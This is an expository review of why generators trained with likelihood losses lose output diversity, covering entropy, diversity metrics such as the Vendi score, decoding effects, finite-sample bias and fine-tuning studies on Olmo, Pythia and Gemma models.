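# Diversity collapse in generators trained with likelihood losses, and loss designs that sustain novel outputs

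## Basic terms of likelihood training, diversity and novelty

A generator is a model that learns a probability distribution from examples and draws outputs at random from it, such as texts, images or inputs for a computer program. Diversity collapse is a fall in the variety of those outputs during training, to well below what the task or the examples allow. In *A Generative Neural Network Framework for Automated Software Testing*, Joffe and Clark (2020) trained a generator of test inputs with the standard loss, cross-entropy, and found that its outputs were varied at first but then settled on a few preferred ones. When they added a term to the loss, the generator kept producing new inputs for as long as they ran it, and they could not explain why.

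### Probabilities, temperature and loss

A neural generator first computes a score for each possible output. Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "My favourite fruit is the", its vocabulary contains only apple, pear and plum, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Here e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1 add up to 11.11, so apple gets 0.67, pear 0.24 and plum 0.09. Sampling means drawing a word at random with these probabilities, so the model produces apple about two times in three. A real model samples every token (a word or a piece of one) this way, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

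Temperature divides the scores before the softmax. Values below 1 exaggerate the differences between options, and values above 1 reduce them. Near zero, the model gives its top choice every time. The table shows the effect next to imaginary training data in which half the people say apple and the rest split evenly.

| | Training data | Generator, temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
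| apple | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| pear | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| plum | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| entropy (bits) | 1.50 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 1.47 |

Raising the temperature flattens the distribution a model samples from. In their lecture slides *Text Generation*, Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn that flat distributions give incoherent text and peaked ones give repetitive text. In their example, Mistral-7B at temperature 3 begins with a professor on the phone and a sentence later has become incoherent, with mentions of Russia and the Central time zone.

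Entropy, in the bottom row of the table, is the average of −log p over the outputs of a distribution, and it measures how uncertain the next draw is. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. *Some Information Theory* (McAllester, 2023) gives the example of 256 equally likely values, which have an entropy of 8 bits.

Training compares the generator with the data. The likelihood of the training examples is the probability that the generator gives to them. Since that is a product of many small numbers, practitioners take its logarithm, flip the sign and average over the N examples:

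loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ)

This is the cross-entropy loss, and minimising it maximises the likelihood. At temperature 1, the fruit model's loss is 0.59 bits for every apple in the data, 2.03 for every pear and 3.47 for every plum, an average of 1.67 bits. No generator can average below 1.50 bits on this data, because that is the entropy of the data. The remaining 0.17 bits are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the generator, which is zero only when the two distributions match. So cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence, and training can reduce only the KL divergence.

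Most generators answer a prompt, so the relevant quantity is conditional entropy, the uncertainty left about the output once the input is known. McGill's *Information Theory*, a chapter of course notes, describes it as the number of bits needed to send a message about y when sender and receiver have both seen x. This is 1.5 bits for a favourite fruit in the example and about zero for the capital of France. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has no diversity but is correct, so the definition of diversity collapse has to mention how much variety the task allows.

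### The latent code

Some generators have a second source of randomness besides the final draw. They receive a latent code, written z, which is a random or encoded vector or symbol that selects among the possible outputs. In many image generators, z is a vector of random noise. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) uses a latent code for text. An encoder turns a passage into vectors, another network learns to make similar vectors from noise, and a decoder turns those new vectors into words.

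Mutual information measures how much the code affects the output. It is the amount by which knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the code z is one of four equally likely symbols. If every output identifies its symbol, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the decoder draws from the same distribution for every z, the mutual information is zero. The outputs can still vary in that case because the decoder samples its words, but the code doesn't affect them.

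People use "reconstruction" for two different penalties. An output reconstruction loss penalises the distance between a generated output and one reference output. A latent-recovery loss, also known as latent consistency, penalises the error in inferring the latent code from the generated output. The term Joffe and Clark added is a latent-recovery loss.

### Diversity, novelty, validity and coverage

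Diversity is how different the outputs in a set are from one another. Novelty is how different an output is from something outside the set, either the training data or everything the generator has produced before, and the choice matters. Validity means that an output is fit for its purpose, such as an input the program accepts or a correct answer. Coverage is how much of the variety in the data the outputs include. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) similarly distinguishes between diversity scores computed from the generated samples alone, recall and coverage scores that also need real data, and tests for novelty or memorisation.

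A generator can easily have some of these properties without the others. Strings of random characters differ from one another and from any training text, so they are diverse and novel, but useless. They may not even be diverse in the way that matters, because a program under test rejects most of Joffe and Clark's random strings in the same way, so a thousand different strings can exercise a single behaviour. A generator that perfectly copies a varied dataset has diversity, validity and full coverage, but no novelty with respect to that dataset. If a generator outputs the same good new joke every time, it has novelty with respect to its training data but no diversity.

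Language models give a less artificial example. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models of the time and counted the meaningfully different ones. The tiny Llama 3.2-1B had the most, with 6.74 out of ten, while the far larger Llama 3.1-405B had only 3.20. But on a score from 1 to 10 that gives credit only for answers that are both new and good, the larger model did better, with 3.39 against 2.81.

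Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, divide diversity into three parts, using a scheme Stirling published in 2007. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. In the fruit example, adding "cherry" would raise variety, making "plum" as common as "apple" would raise balance, and replacing "plum" with "coconut" would probably raise disparity.

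### Other failures called collapse

In a generative adversarial network, a generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes mode collapse in these networks as the generator mapping several different codes z to the same output. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. For instance, a generator may produce many pictures of the same dog from different angles. Zhang and colleagues also use the term for language models, but they measure only low output diversity, and no discriminator is involved.

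Posterior collapse is a failure of the variational autoencoder, a model whose encoder assigns each input a distribution over codes and whose decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn from that distribution. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the failure as the encoder's distribution converging to the prior, a fixed distribution over codes that does not depend on the input. In the extreme case, the mutual information between data and code is near zero, and the decoder has learned to reconstruct inputs without using the code.

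Representation collapse happens in a network's embeddings, the vectors it computes to represent its inputs, so it can occur even if the network isn't a generator. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes it as occurring when "distinct inputs become indistinguishable".

"Model collapse" is the least consistently used of these terms. It refers to what goes wrong over generations of models trained on model-made data, including in a self-training loop, where a generator trains repeatedly on its own outputs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some describe lost variety, such as variance shrinking towards zero or rare kinds of data disappearing. Others describe rising error on real data, which can have causes other than lost variety.

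### Measures of diversity and novelty

The oldest of the common diversity measures for text counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) gives the plain version as the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. For example, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four word pairs, three of them distinct, for a score of 0.75. Longer texts repeat themselves more by chance, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) instead divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from T random draws from a vocabulary of size V, which is V·(1 − ((V−1)/V)ᵀ).

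Either way, the count measures only wording. "The physician was late" and "our doctor didn't arrive on time" share no word pair, so they get a perfect diversity score even though they mean nearly the same thing. Mean pairwise embedding distance is meant to fix this. A separate model turns each output into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. It is 0 when all outputs get the same vector and near 1 when they are unrelated.

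Lexical and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues sampled stories from checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open language model, before and after the further training that turned it into a reasoning assistant. The lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more varied in wording but more alike in content, so the n-gram count alone would have shown a large gain in diversity.

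Embedding distance depends on the embedding model, and Zhang and colleagues complain that such similarity scores can exaggerate the differences between paraphrases or miss differences that matter to a reader. Averaging the distances is also a problem. Su and colleagues built series of datasets in which only variety, only balance or only disparity changed, and checked whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked them correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three.

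Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score is an attempt at something easier to interpret: the effective number of different items in a sample. Put the similarities between n samples into an n × n table K, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to one, so they behave like probabilities. The score is e raised to their entropy:

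Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose 16 samples form two equal groups, with samples identical within a group and unrelated across groups. K then consists of two 8 × 8 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. After division by 16, each block contributes one eigenvalue of 8/16 = ½, and the other 14 eigenvalues are zero. The entropy is ln 2, so the score is 2. If the groups have 12 and 4 members instead, the eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼ and the score drops to about 1.75, because the score depends on how evenly the samples are divided as well as on the number of groups.

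If the same 16 samples form two, four or eight equal groups, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, while the mean pairwise distance is 0.53, 0.80 or 0.93. With eight groups, the mean distance is already close to its maximum of 1, so it can barely increase as more groups are added.

The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of samples, and Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected value of its logarithm never falls as the sample grows, so scores are comparable only between samples of the same size. Karouzos and colleagues point out that when the Vendi score and the mean distance use the same embeddings, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The score also does not test whether samples are valid, and Friedman and Dieng say that it needs a quality measure beside it.

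Trusting a quality score alone is the reverse mistake, and it is at least as easy to make. Generative perplexity measures how predictable another language model finds a text, and a lower score is meant to indicate better text. When Meshchaninov and colleagues raised the noise in their decoder's training from 3 to 4, generative perplexity improved from 66.3 to 38.1. But the entropy of the words within each text fell from 4.25 to 2.19, against 4.27 for real text, and a score of overall closeness to real text fell from 89.1 to 0.4. Perplexity had improved because the generator had collapsed and was producing very predictable text.

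All of these measures describe a set of outputs at one moment. For a generator that is meant to keep finding new things, one can also measure novelty over time by counting the outputs that differ from everything it produced before. This requires a rule for when two outputs are the same. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from the other, so a story with the same plot and new names does not count. They trained a classifier to apply this rule, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. Joffe and Clark compare execution traces, the records of which paths a program takes on a given input, and regard diversity as lost when 20 rounds of generation and training bring no new trace. This test is lenient, because one new trace in 20 rounds is enough to pass, however similar it is to the old ones.

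## What cross-entropy asks for, and how finite data and decoding narrow the output

The simplest explanation for diversity collapse is that cross-entropy causes it, which requires three things: the loss must be lowest for a narrow distribution, training must get close to that minimum, and the narrowness must come from the trained distribution rather than from how people sample from it. The first depends on the data. The generator with the lowest loss is exactly as varied as the data if every context has plenty of examples, but if a context has only one example, it always gives the same output for that context.

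### The minimum of cross-entropy

Take a single context, such as the fruit question. Let yₖ be the share of training answers that are answer k, and pₖ the probability that the generator gives to k. The average loss, −Σ yₖ ln pₖ, exceeds the entropy of the data by the KL divergence, −Σ yₖ ln(pₖ/yₖ). Every positive number x satisfies ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the answers that occur in the data therefore gives

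Σ yₖ ln(pₖ/yₖ) ≤ Σ yₖ(pₖ/yₖ − 1) = Σ pₖ − Σ yₖ ≤ 0

So the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if pₖ = yₖ for every answer. If half the people say apple, the best possible generator outputs apple half the time.

The slope of the loss leads to the same conclusion. The slope with respect to answer k's score is pₖ − yₖ. The fruit model from the previous section gives apple 0.67 when the data has 0.50, and plum 0.09 when the data has 0.25. The slopes are +0.17 and −0.16, so training with cross-entropy lowers apple's score and raises plum's, which makes this generator more diverse.

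*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) extends this to a whole training set by grouping all occurrences of the same context. "She is excellent at her role as a" might come before "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", each with its own frequency, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces those frequencies. Thrampoulidis also analyzed gradient descent run forever on a linear model with enough parameters. The difference between the scores of two words that followed the context settles at the logarithm of their frequency ratio, so a word twice as common as another ends up ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher. The scores of words that never followed the context keep falling relative to the rest, so long training removes only the continuations that the data lacks.

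### Losses on single outputs

*On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) gives an argument that seems to contradict this. It considers a model that produces one output ŷ for an input and receives a penalty f(y, ŷ) that depends on the true answer y. Each possible output has a fixed expected penalty over the true answers. If the model varies its outputs, its expected penalty is a weighted average of these values, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. So the optimum is to always produce the output with the lowest expected penalty. The paper concludes that this kind of supervised learning necessarily loses its diversity at the global optimum.

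For example, suppose the true answers to a question are A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the penalty is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. A model that always answers A has an expected penalty of 0.40. A model that gives each answer at its true frequency does worse, with an expected penalty of 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54.

Cross-entropy also averages over individual training examples, but it scores the probability the model gave to the true answer, not an answer the model happened to produce. The expected mismatch penalty is linear in the model's probabilities, so its minimum lies at an extreme, with all the probability on one answer. The negative logarithm is curved, and it goes to infinity as a probability goes to zero. A model that always answers A has an infinite cross-entropy loss as soon as one person answers B. As Guttenberg and colleagues point out, the softmax lets a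 network settle on one output per input, where that output is a whole probability distribution and can have plenty of entropy. (A loss that penalises only the best of several sampled outputs also has a varied optimum.)

The pointwise argument holds for penalties on the distance between a generated output and a single reference, including penalties added to a likelihood loss, but it doesn't apply to cross-entropy itself.

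### One answer per context

The proof above shows that the best generator matches the training data, which may be much narrower than the true distribution. Suppose the training set contains the 60/30/10 question only once, with the answer A. Then y is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, a one-hot target. The slope for A is p − 1, which is negative until p reaches 1. The softmax can't give exactly 1 with finite scores, so training keeps widening the gap between A's score and the others. With a gap of 5, A's probability is 0.987, and with a gap of 10 it is 0.9999. The true distribution has an entropy of 0.90 nats, while the optimum has zero. The one recorded answer also had a 40% chance of being B or C, in which case the generator would learn to put nearly all its probability on a minority answer.

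A few dozen tokens into an ordinary passage, the exact context has probably never occurred before, unless somebody copied it, so the training set usually contains only one continuation for it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, and a language model conditions on hundreds or thousands of tokens. Thrampoulidis calls a training set in which every context has only one continuation essentially improbable for language, because contexts repeat. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) likewise describes the targets as sparse frequency tables rather than single answers. Both descriptions are convincing for short contexts, which are more likely to repeat.

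A real network still may not reach the one-hot optimum. It uses the same weights for similar contexts, so if "my favourite fruit is" is followed by "apple" in the training data and "the fruit I like best is" by "plum", the network will tend to give some probability to both words in both places. It has to memorise the examples to become certain. Whether it does depends on the size of the network, the number of passes over the data and when training stops, none of which is part of the loss.

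*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) describes training pretrained language models on a very small set of texts until the training loss was nearly zero. As expected from the one-hot argument, the models' predictions became much sharper, and their loss on new text got significantly worse. But when decoding always picked the most likely next token, their texts were less repetitive than those of the original models, and people preferred them. Shuffling the training data led to noticeably different predictions, so the data alone didn't determine which tokens ended up with high probability.

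*Beyond Temperature* (2026) reports the same gain in lexical diversity for stories, writing prompts and news, and attributes it to a change in the ranking of candidate tokens. Lowering the temperature can't do this, because it never changes which token ranks first. These results suggest that sharper predictions don't always make text duller. But a model that always picks the most likely token still returns the same text every time it gets the same prompt, however varied the wording within that text.

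### What decoding does to a good distribution

Decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, can narrow the output of even a perfectly trained model. Besides lowering the temperature, people use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and nucleus (top-p) sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. The table shows the effect of each method on the 60/30/10 question.

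| | A | B | C | entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Generator fitted to one recorded answer, A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| True distribution at temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.59 |
| True distribution with top-p of 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.64 |
| True distribution with greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. This removes a third of the entropy even though the model was exactly right. Greedy decoding and a generator fitted to one answer look the same from their outputs, but sampling again at temperature 1 distinguishes them, because B and C reappear if decoding removed them but not if training did.

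People narrow the distribution on purpose because long texts go wrong without it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with their loss on human text. It tested four model families, with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. The loss per token on human text was stable or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy per token of the models' own text was higher than that loss, and the gap grew with length. Their explanation is that a model occasionally samples a rare token, which stays in its context and makes the next tokens harder to predict. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. Their theory predicts that, for stories, the mismatch is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.10, so cutting it by a factor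 of ten would take 10¹⁰ times as much data.

The pretrained models had too much entropy, although some of it was incoherence rather than useful variety. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that likelihood training alone gives too little.

Cao and colleagues measure diversity by the loss on human text, which is low only if a model gives reasonable probability to everything people write. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised this loss, and so did instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Similarly, in the 60/30/10 question, a temperature of 0.5 reduces entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats but raises the loss on the true answers from 0.90 to 1.02. Cao and colleagues also prove that one could correct the entropy without raising the loss, given accurate predictions of how much entropy would follow each candidate token. Their procedure is impractical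 because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

### Generators compared with their own training data

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found a shortfall in diversity, whereas Cao and colleagues found an excess. They studied models with public training data: OLMo, trained on Dolma, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, both trained on The Pile. In the main experiment, they took 20,000 pairs from the training text, each a three-token prefix and its two-token continuation. They then had the models continue the same prefixes using greedy decoding, top-p sampling at 0.9, and ancestral sampling, which draws from the full distribution.

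Their measure is a conditional version of the Vendi score. They embed the prefixes and continuations, then build a similarity table in which two prefix-continuation pairs are similar only if both their prefixes and their continuations are similar. They take the entropy of this table, subtract the entropy of the table for prefixes alone, and raise e to the result. The last column below shows how far ancestral sampling falls short of the training data.

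| | Training data | Greedy | Top-p 0.9 | Ancestral | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo, 1B | 338.6 | 218.9 | 287.3 | 297.3 | 12% |
| Pythia, 1B | 262.6 | 176.4 | 232.2 | 241.8 | 8% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 260.0 | 179.4 | 229.6 | 238.5 | 8% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 339.2 | 227.4 | 284.6 | 298.4 | 12% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 265.9 | 174.1 | 230.3 | 239.5 | 10% |

Most of the gap under greedy decoding comes from the decoding method. For the 1B OLMo model, the gap is 0.44 nats with greedy decoding and 0.13 nats with ancestral sampling, so sampling from the model's full distribution removes about 70% of it. The remaining gap doesn't shrink in the larger models.

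The scores are meaningful only for comparing rows of text with the same prefixes, and they don't measure how many continuations a model has for one prefix. Greedy decoding gives exactly one continuation per prefix, so its true conditional entropy is zero, but OLMo still scores 219. This is because the embedding treats many different prefixes as similar, so different continuations of similar prefixes count as variety.

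Wu and Farnia's count of country names in OLMo's continuations supports the comparison. They converted the frequencies into an effective number of equally common countries, which was 54.4 in the training text, 41.9 with ancestral sampling and 26.9 with greedy decoding. The UK and the United States made up about 40% of country mentions with greedy decoding, compared with less than 13% in the training text. Mentions of sports and occupations narrowed in the same order.

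Part of the remaining gap may come from the experiment's design, because the prefixes open paragraphs taken from anywhere in a document. In training, a model usually had the text before such a paragraph as context, but in the experiment it had only the paragraph's first three tokens. The real continuations still reflect the missing text, and a model may fall back on generic ones without it. If so, longer prefixes should reduce the gap, and they do. For OLMo with 64-token continuations, the shortfall under ancestral sampling is 6% with a prefix of 8 tokens and 3.6% with 32. But Wu and Farnia explain this trend differently, arguing that a longer prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations for a model to miss.

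Wu and Farnia's study and that of Cao and colleagues both include Pythia models and report opposite results for them, but they measure different things. Cao and colleagues use the model's own token probabilities over texts of up to 1,024 tokens, which are long enough for errors to build up. Wu and Farnia compare embeddings of continuations of at most 64 tokens. A model can be very uncertain about each next token and still mention fewer countries than its training text does.

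Wu and Farnia found the same kind of shortfall in images generated from a class label. Real ImageNet photographs scored 54.2, compared with 50.0 for the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 and 17.0 for BigGAN. BigGAN trains against a discriminator and has no likelihood loss, so cross-entropy can't be the cause of every such gap.

### How much a finite sample can explain

Farnia and colleagues propose a statistical cause. A finite sample has, on average, less entropy than the distribution it came from, so a generator that fits the sample inherits the loss. The reason is that entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of distributions has at least the average entropy of its parts. Averaged over all the samples one could have drawn, the observed frequencies equal the true ones, so the average entropy of the samples can't exceed the true entropy. For K possible outputs and N examples, with N much larger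 than K, the expected loss in nats is approximately

(K − 1) / (2N)

With ten recorded answers to the 60/30/10 question, this approximation gives 2/20 = 0.10 nats. The exact figure is 0.11, so the recorded answers have an average entropy of 0.78 instead of 0.90. C has a 35% chance of not appearing among them. With only one recorded answer, the approximation is inaccurate, and all 0.90 nats of entropy are lost.

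Wu and Farnia give the version for conditional entropy, where K − 1 becomes the number of possible prompt–answer pairs minus the number of possible prompts. If there are M prompts with K possible answers each, the entropy lost is M(K − 1)/(2N), which for a given K depends only on N/M, the number of examples per prompt. A thousand prompts with ten training examples each therefore lose as much entropy per prompt as a single prompt with ten examples. Even a huge dataset does not prevent this loss if each prompt occurs only once, as is common in fine-tuning.

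This bias can't explain the gaps in the table above. Wu and Farnia compared each model with its own training data, and a model that fitted this data perfectly would be equally diverse, even if the data were less diverse than the language as a whole. The one-hot argument can't explain the gaps either, because a model that had memorised every continuation would reproduce their full variety across prefixes. The size of the evaluation sample isn't the cause, since both sides of each comparison have the same number of pairs. Either something kept the models from matching the training distribution, or the short prefixes put them at a disadvantage.

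Farnia and colleagues tested their explanation by training image generators on less data. StyleGAN-XL, another generator that trains against a discriminator, had a Vendi score of 2,203 after training on all of ImageNet, 1,432 after training on half and 255 after training on a tenth. The dataset scored 2,534. For a latent diffusion model trained on photographs of faces, the score fell from 295 with all the data to 261 with half and 170 with a quarter. The face dataset scored 514.

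Less data reduced diversity, but the formula fits these numbers poorly. StyleGAN-XL's gap with the full dataset is 0.14 nats. With the Vendi score of 2,534 as a rough guide to K, the formula predicts a gap of 0.001 nats for a million training images, about 1% of the actual gap. K would have to be around 280,000 to explain the full gap. This check is rough because the Vendi score isn't a count of categories. The formula also predicts that the gap would double with half the data and grow tenfold with a tenth of it, but the gap actually grew fourfold and sixteenfold.

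Farnia and colleagues compute Vendi scores on at most 20,000 images. If the smallest training set was a random 100,000 images, then 20,000 random draws from it would include about 9% repeats but otherwise be as varied as draws from the full dataset. A generator that only reproduced its training images would therefore have scored close to 2,534, not 255. Farnia and colleagues also note that the overfitted models didn't replicate their training images well enough to recover the diversity. So most of the drop came from how the model learned from a small dataset, rather than from a lack of variety in the dataset.

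### Reweighting the outputs

Wu and Farnia also propose a correction that doesn't change the model. They generate ten candidate continuations for each prefix and start with equal weights. An algorithm then shifts weight between the candidates of each prefix to raise the conditional entropy of the whole collection, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Each prefix keeps the same total weight. They prove that the entropy measure is concave, so the problem is convex and the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

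One demonstration used 1,000 sampled completions of a sentence about a vibrant city in "Northern America". Reweighting reduced Vancouver's share from 19.8% to 13.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%. The effective number of different completions rose from 13.3 to 17.3.

In the main test, with 20,000 samples, the score rose by 3 to 4%, from 366 to 377 for OLMo, from 372 to 383 for Pythia and from 341 to 354 for GPT-Neo. Wu and Farnia give no training-data score for these sets of candidates, so we can't tell how much of the gap this closes.

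The method requires no retraining, but a user who wants one continuation has to generate ten. It also processes a batch of prompts together. With N prompts, m candidates each and r numbers to describe each prompt-candidate pair, every step of the algorithm takes on the order of Nmr² + r³ operations. For 20,000 prompts, ten candidates and r = 500, that is about 50 billion operations per step. The method can only redistribute weight among outputs the model has already produced, so it can't add an answer that is missing from the candidates.

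Wu and Farnia prove that moving a model to the nearest distribution with the same entropy as the data can't take it further from the data. The guarantee requires knowing the data's entropy and searching over all distributions, but the practical method has only ten candidates per prompt. Raising entropy above that of the data could make the outputs less realistic.

Wu and Farnia compared reweighting with raising the temperature, which had to reach about 1.9 to match the entropy of OLMo's training data. They estimated that 97.9% of the reweighted output fell within the range of the real continuations, compared with 93.0% at the high temperature. They also measured a separate language model's loss, which is lower for more predictable text. It was 3.71 on the reweighted text, 4.94 on the high-temperature text and 4.68 on real text. Wu and Farnia count the lower loss in favour of reweighting,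 but by this measure the high-temperature text was closer to real text.

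## Fine-tuning on few answers per prompt, and likelihood losses changed to keep variety

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model with cross-entropy loss on chosen pairs of prompts and answers. Most prompts come with a single answer, so the one-hot argument should apply here more than anywhere else. Fine-tuned models tend to give less varied answers than the models they started from, but the answers in fine-tuning data often cover a narrow range too, so the loss may not be the cause.

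### One model family with two sets of fine-tuning data

Karouzos and colleagues tracked diversity across the training of Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

The "Think" models learned from about 2.3 million answers by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason step by step before they answer. The "Instruct" models learned from about 2.2 million answers without reasoning traces, from a wider range of sources that included three versions of GPT. Both lines then went through preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably good answers. Six "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base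 model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in mean pairwise embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Both supervised lines used cross-entropy in the first stage, but the Think line was fine-tuned from the base model and the Instruct line from the fine-tuned Think model. The difference between 38% and 62% therefore can't be attributed to broader data alone. Average diversity fell from 100% to 38%, then rose to 62% when training continued on the broader data. This is evidence that cross-entropy can widen the output of a narrow model, but it doesn't show how much diversity the base model would have lost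 if it had been trained directly on the broader data. The datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, so the advice of Karouzos and colleagues to use more teachers is plausible but untested.

They did rule out one other explanation, that reasoning before answering makes the answers alike. When they made the Think models skip the reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks but diversity didn't recover.

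Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all outputs and among only the correct ones. If the drop disappears among the correct outputs, training mostly removed errors. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, and for two programming benchmarks it was 38% (MBPP) and less than 10% (HumanEval).

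The remaining narrowness matters for methods that sample many answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers to grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4. However, the Think model had little room to improve, because it was already right 93% of the time with one answer, compared with 56% for the base model.

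RL-Zero's 93% is not strong evidence against supervised fine-tuning, because these models also improved much less, and a model that changes little will naturally keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models got 50–61% on GSM8K, and a judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's.

### Cross-entropy with varied human answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested plain cross-entropy on data with known variety. They measure diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

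C(p) = Σ pₖ²

For the 60/30/10 question, the target's collision probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A model that always answers A has a collision probability of 1. The ratio of the model's value to the target's is 1/0.46 = 2.2, so the model has less than half the target's effective number of answers. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the target.

They prove that the gap in collision probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model:

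|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

For instance, a perfect model of the 60/30/10 question sampled at temperature 0.5 has a collision probability of 0.65, a gap of 0.19. Its KL divergence is 0.12 nats, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.35. The bound is loose, but it means that a model whose cross-entropy on the true distribution is close to the minimum can't be much too narrow.

With limited data, one can ask what happens on average over many possible training sets. If b is the average fitted distribution minus the target, the expected gap is

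variance + Σ bₖ² + 2 Σ pₖbₖ

where the variance measures how much the fitted model changes from one training set to another. Suppose each training set has one answer to the 60/30/10 question, and the model memorises it. The average over training sets is exactly 60/30/10, so b is zero, but each single model is certain. The variance is 0.54, which is the whole gap between 1 and 0.46. The variance and squared bias can only make a model narrower than the target. The last term can be negative, for example when a model starts out with its probability spread too widely.

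To see which effect is stronger, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. The models, which started from random weights, were too varied with the smallest training sets but too narrow with most of the larger ones.

They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three opinion surveys. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group and a survey question, and the target was one respondent's choice. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. The fourth model had started close to 1. Small training sets raised its ratio, to as much as 2.22 on the US General Social Survey, and larger ones brought it back near 1.

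3,000 answers is surprisingly few, because Skobelev and colleagues evaluated at least 8,015 combinations of question and group per survey. With 3,000 answers, most combinations had no training answer, so the models must have learned from the answers to similar prompts. The researchers also stopped training before the models could memorise the answers. Training on one answer per prompt therefore doesn't cause collapse as long as similar prompts have different answers and training doesn't go on for too long. Collapse may be easier to avoid with multiple-choice questions than with essays.

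For longer outputs, the experiment used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, and compared the structure of the programs. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human ones, and the Gemma models' were less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four models closer to the human level.

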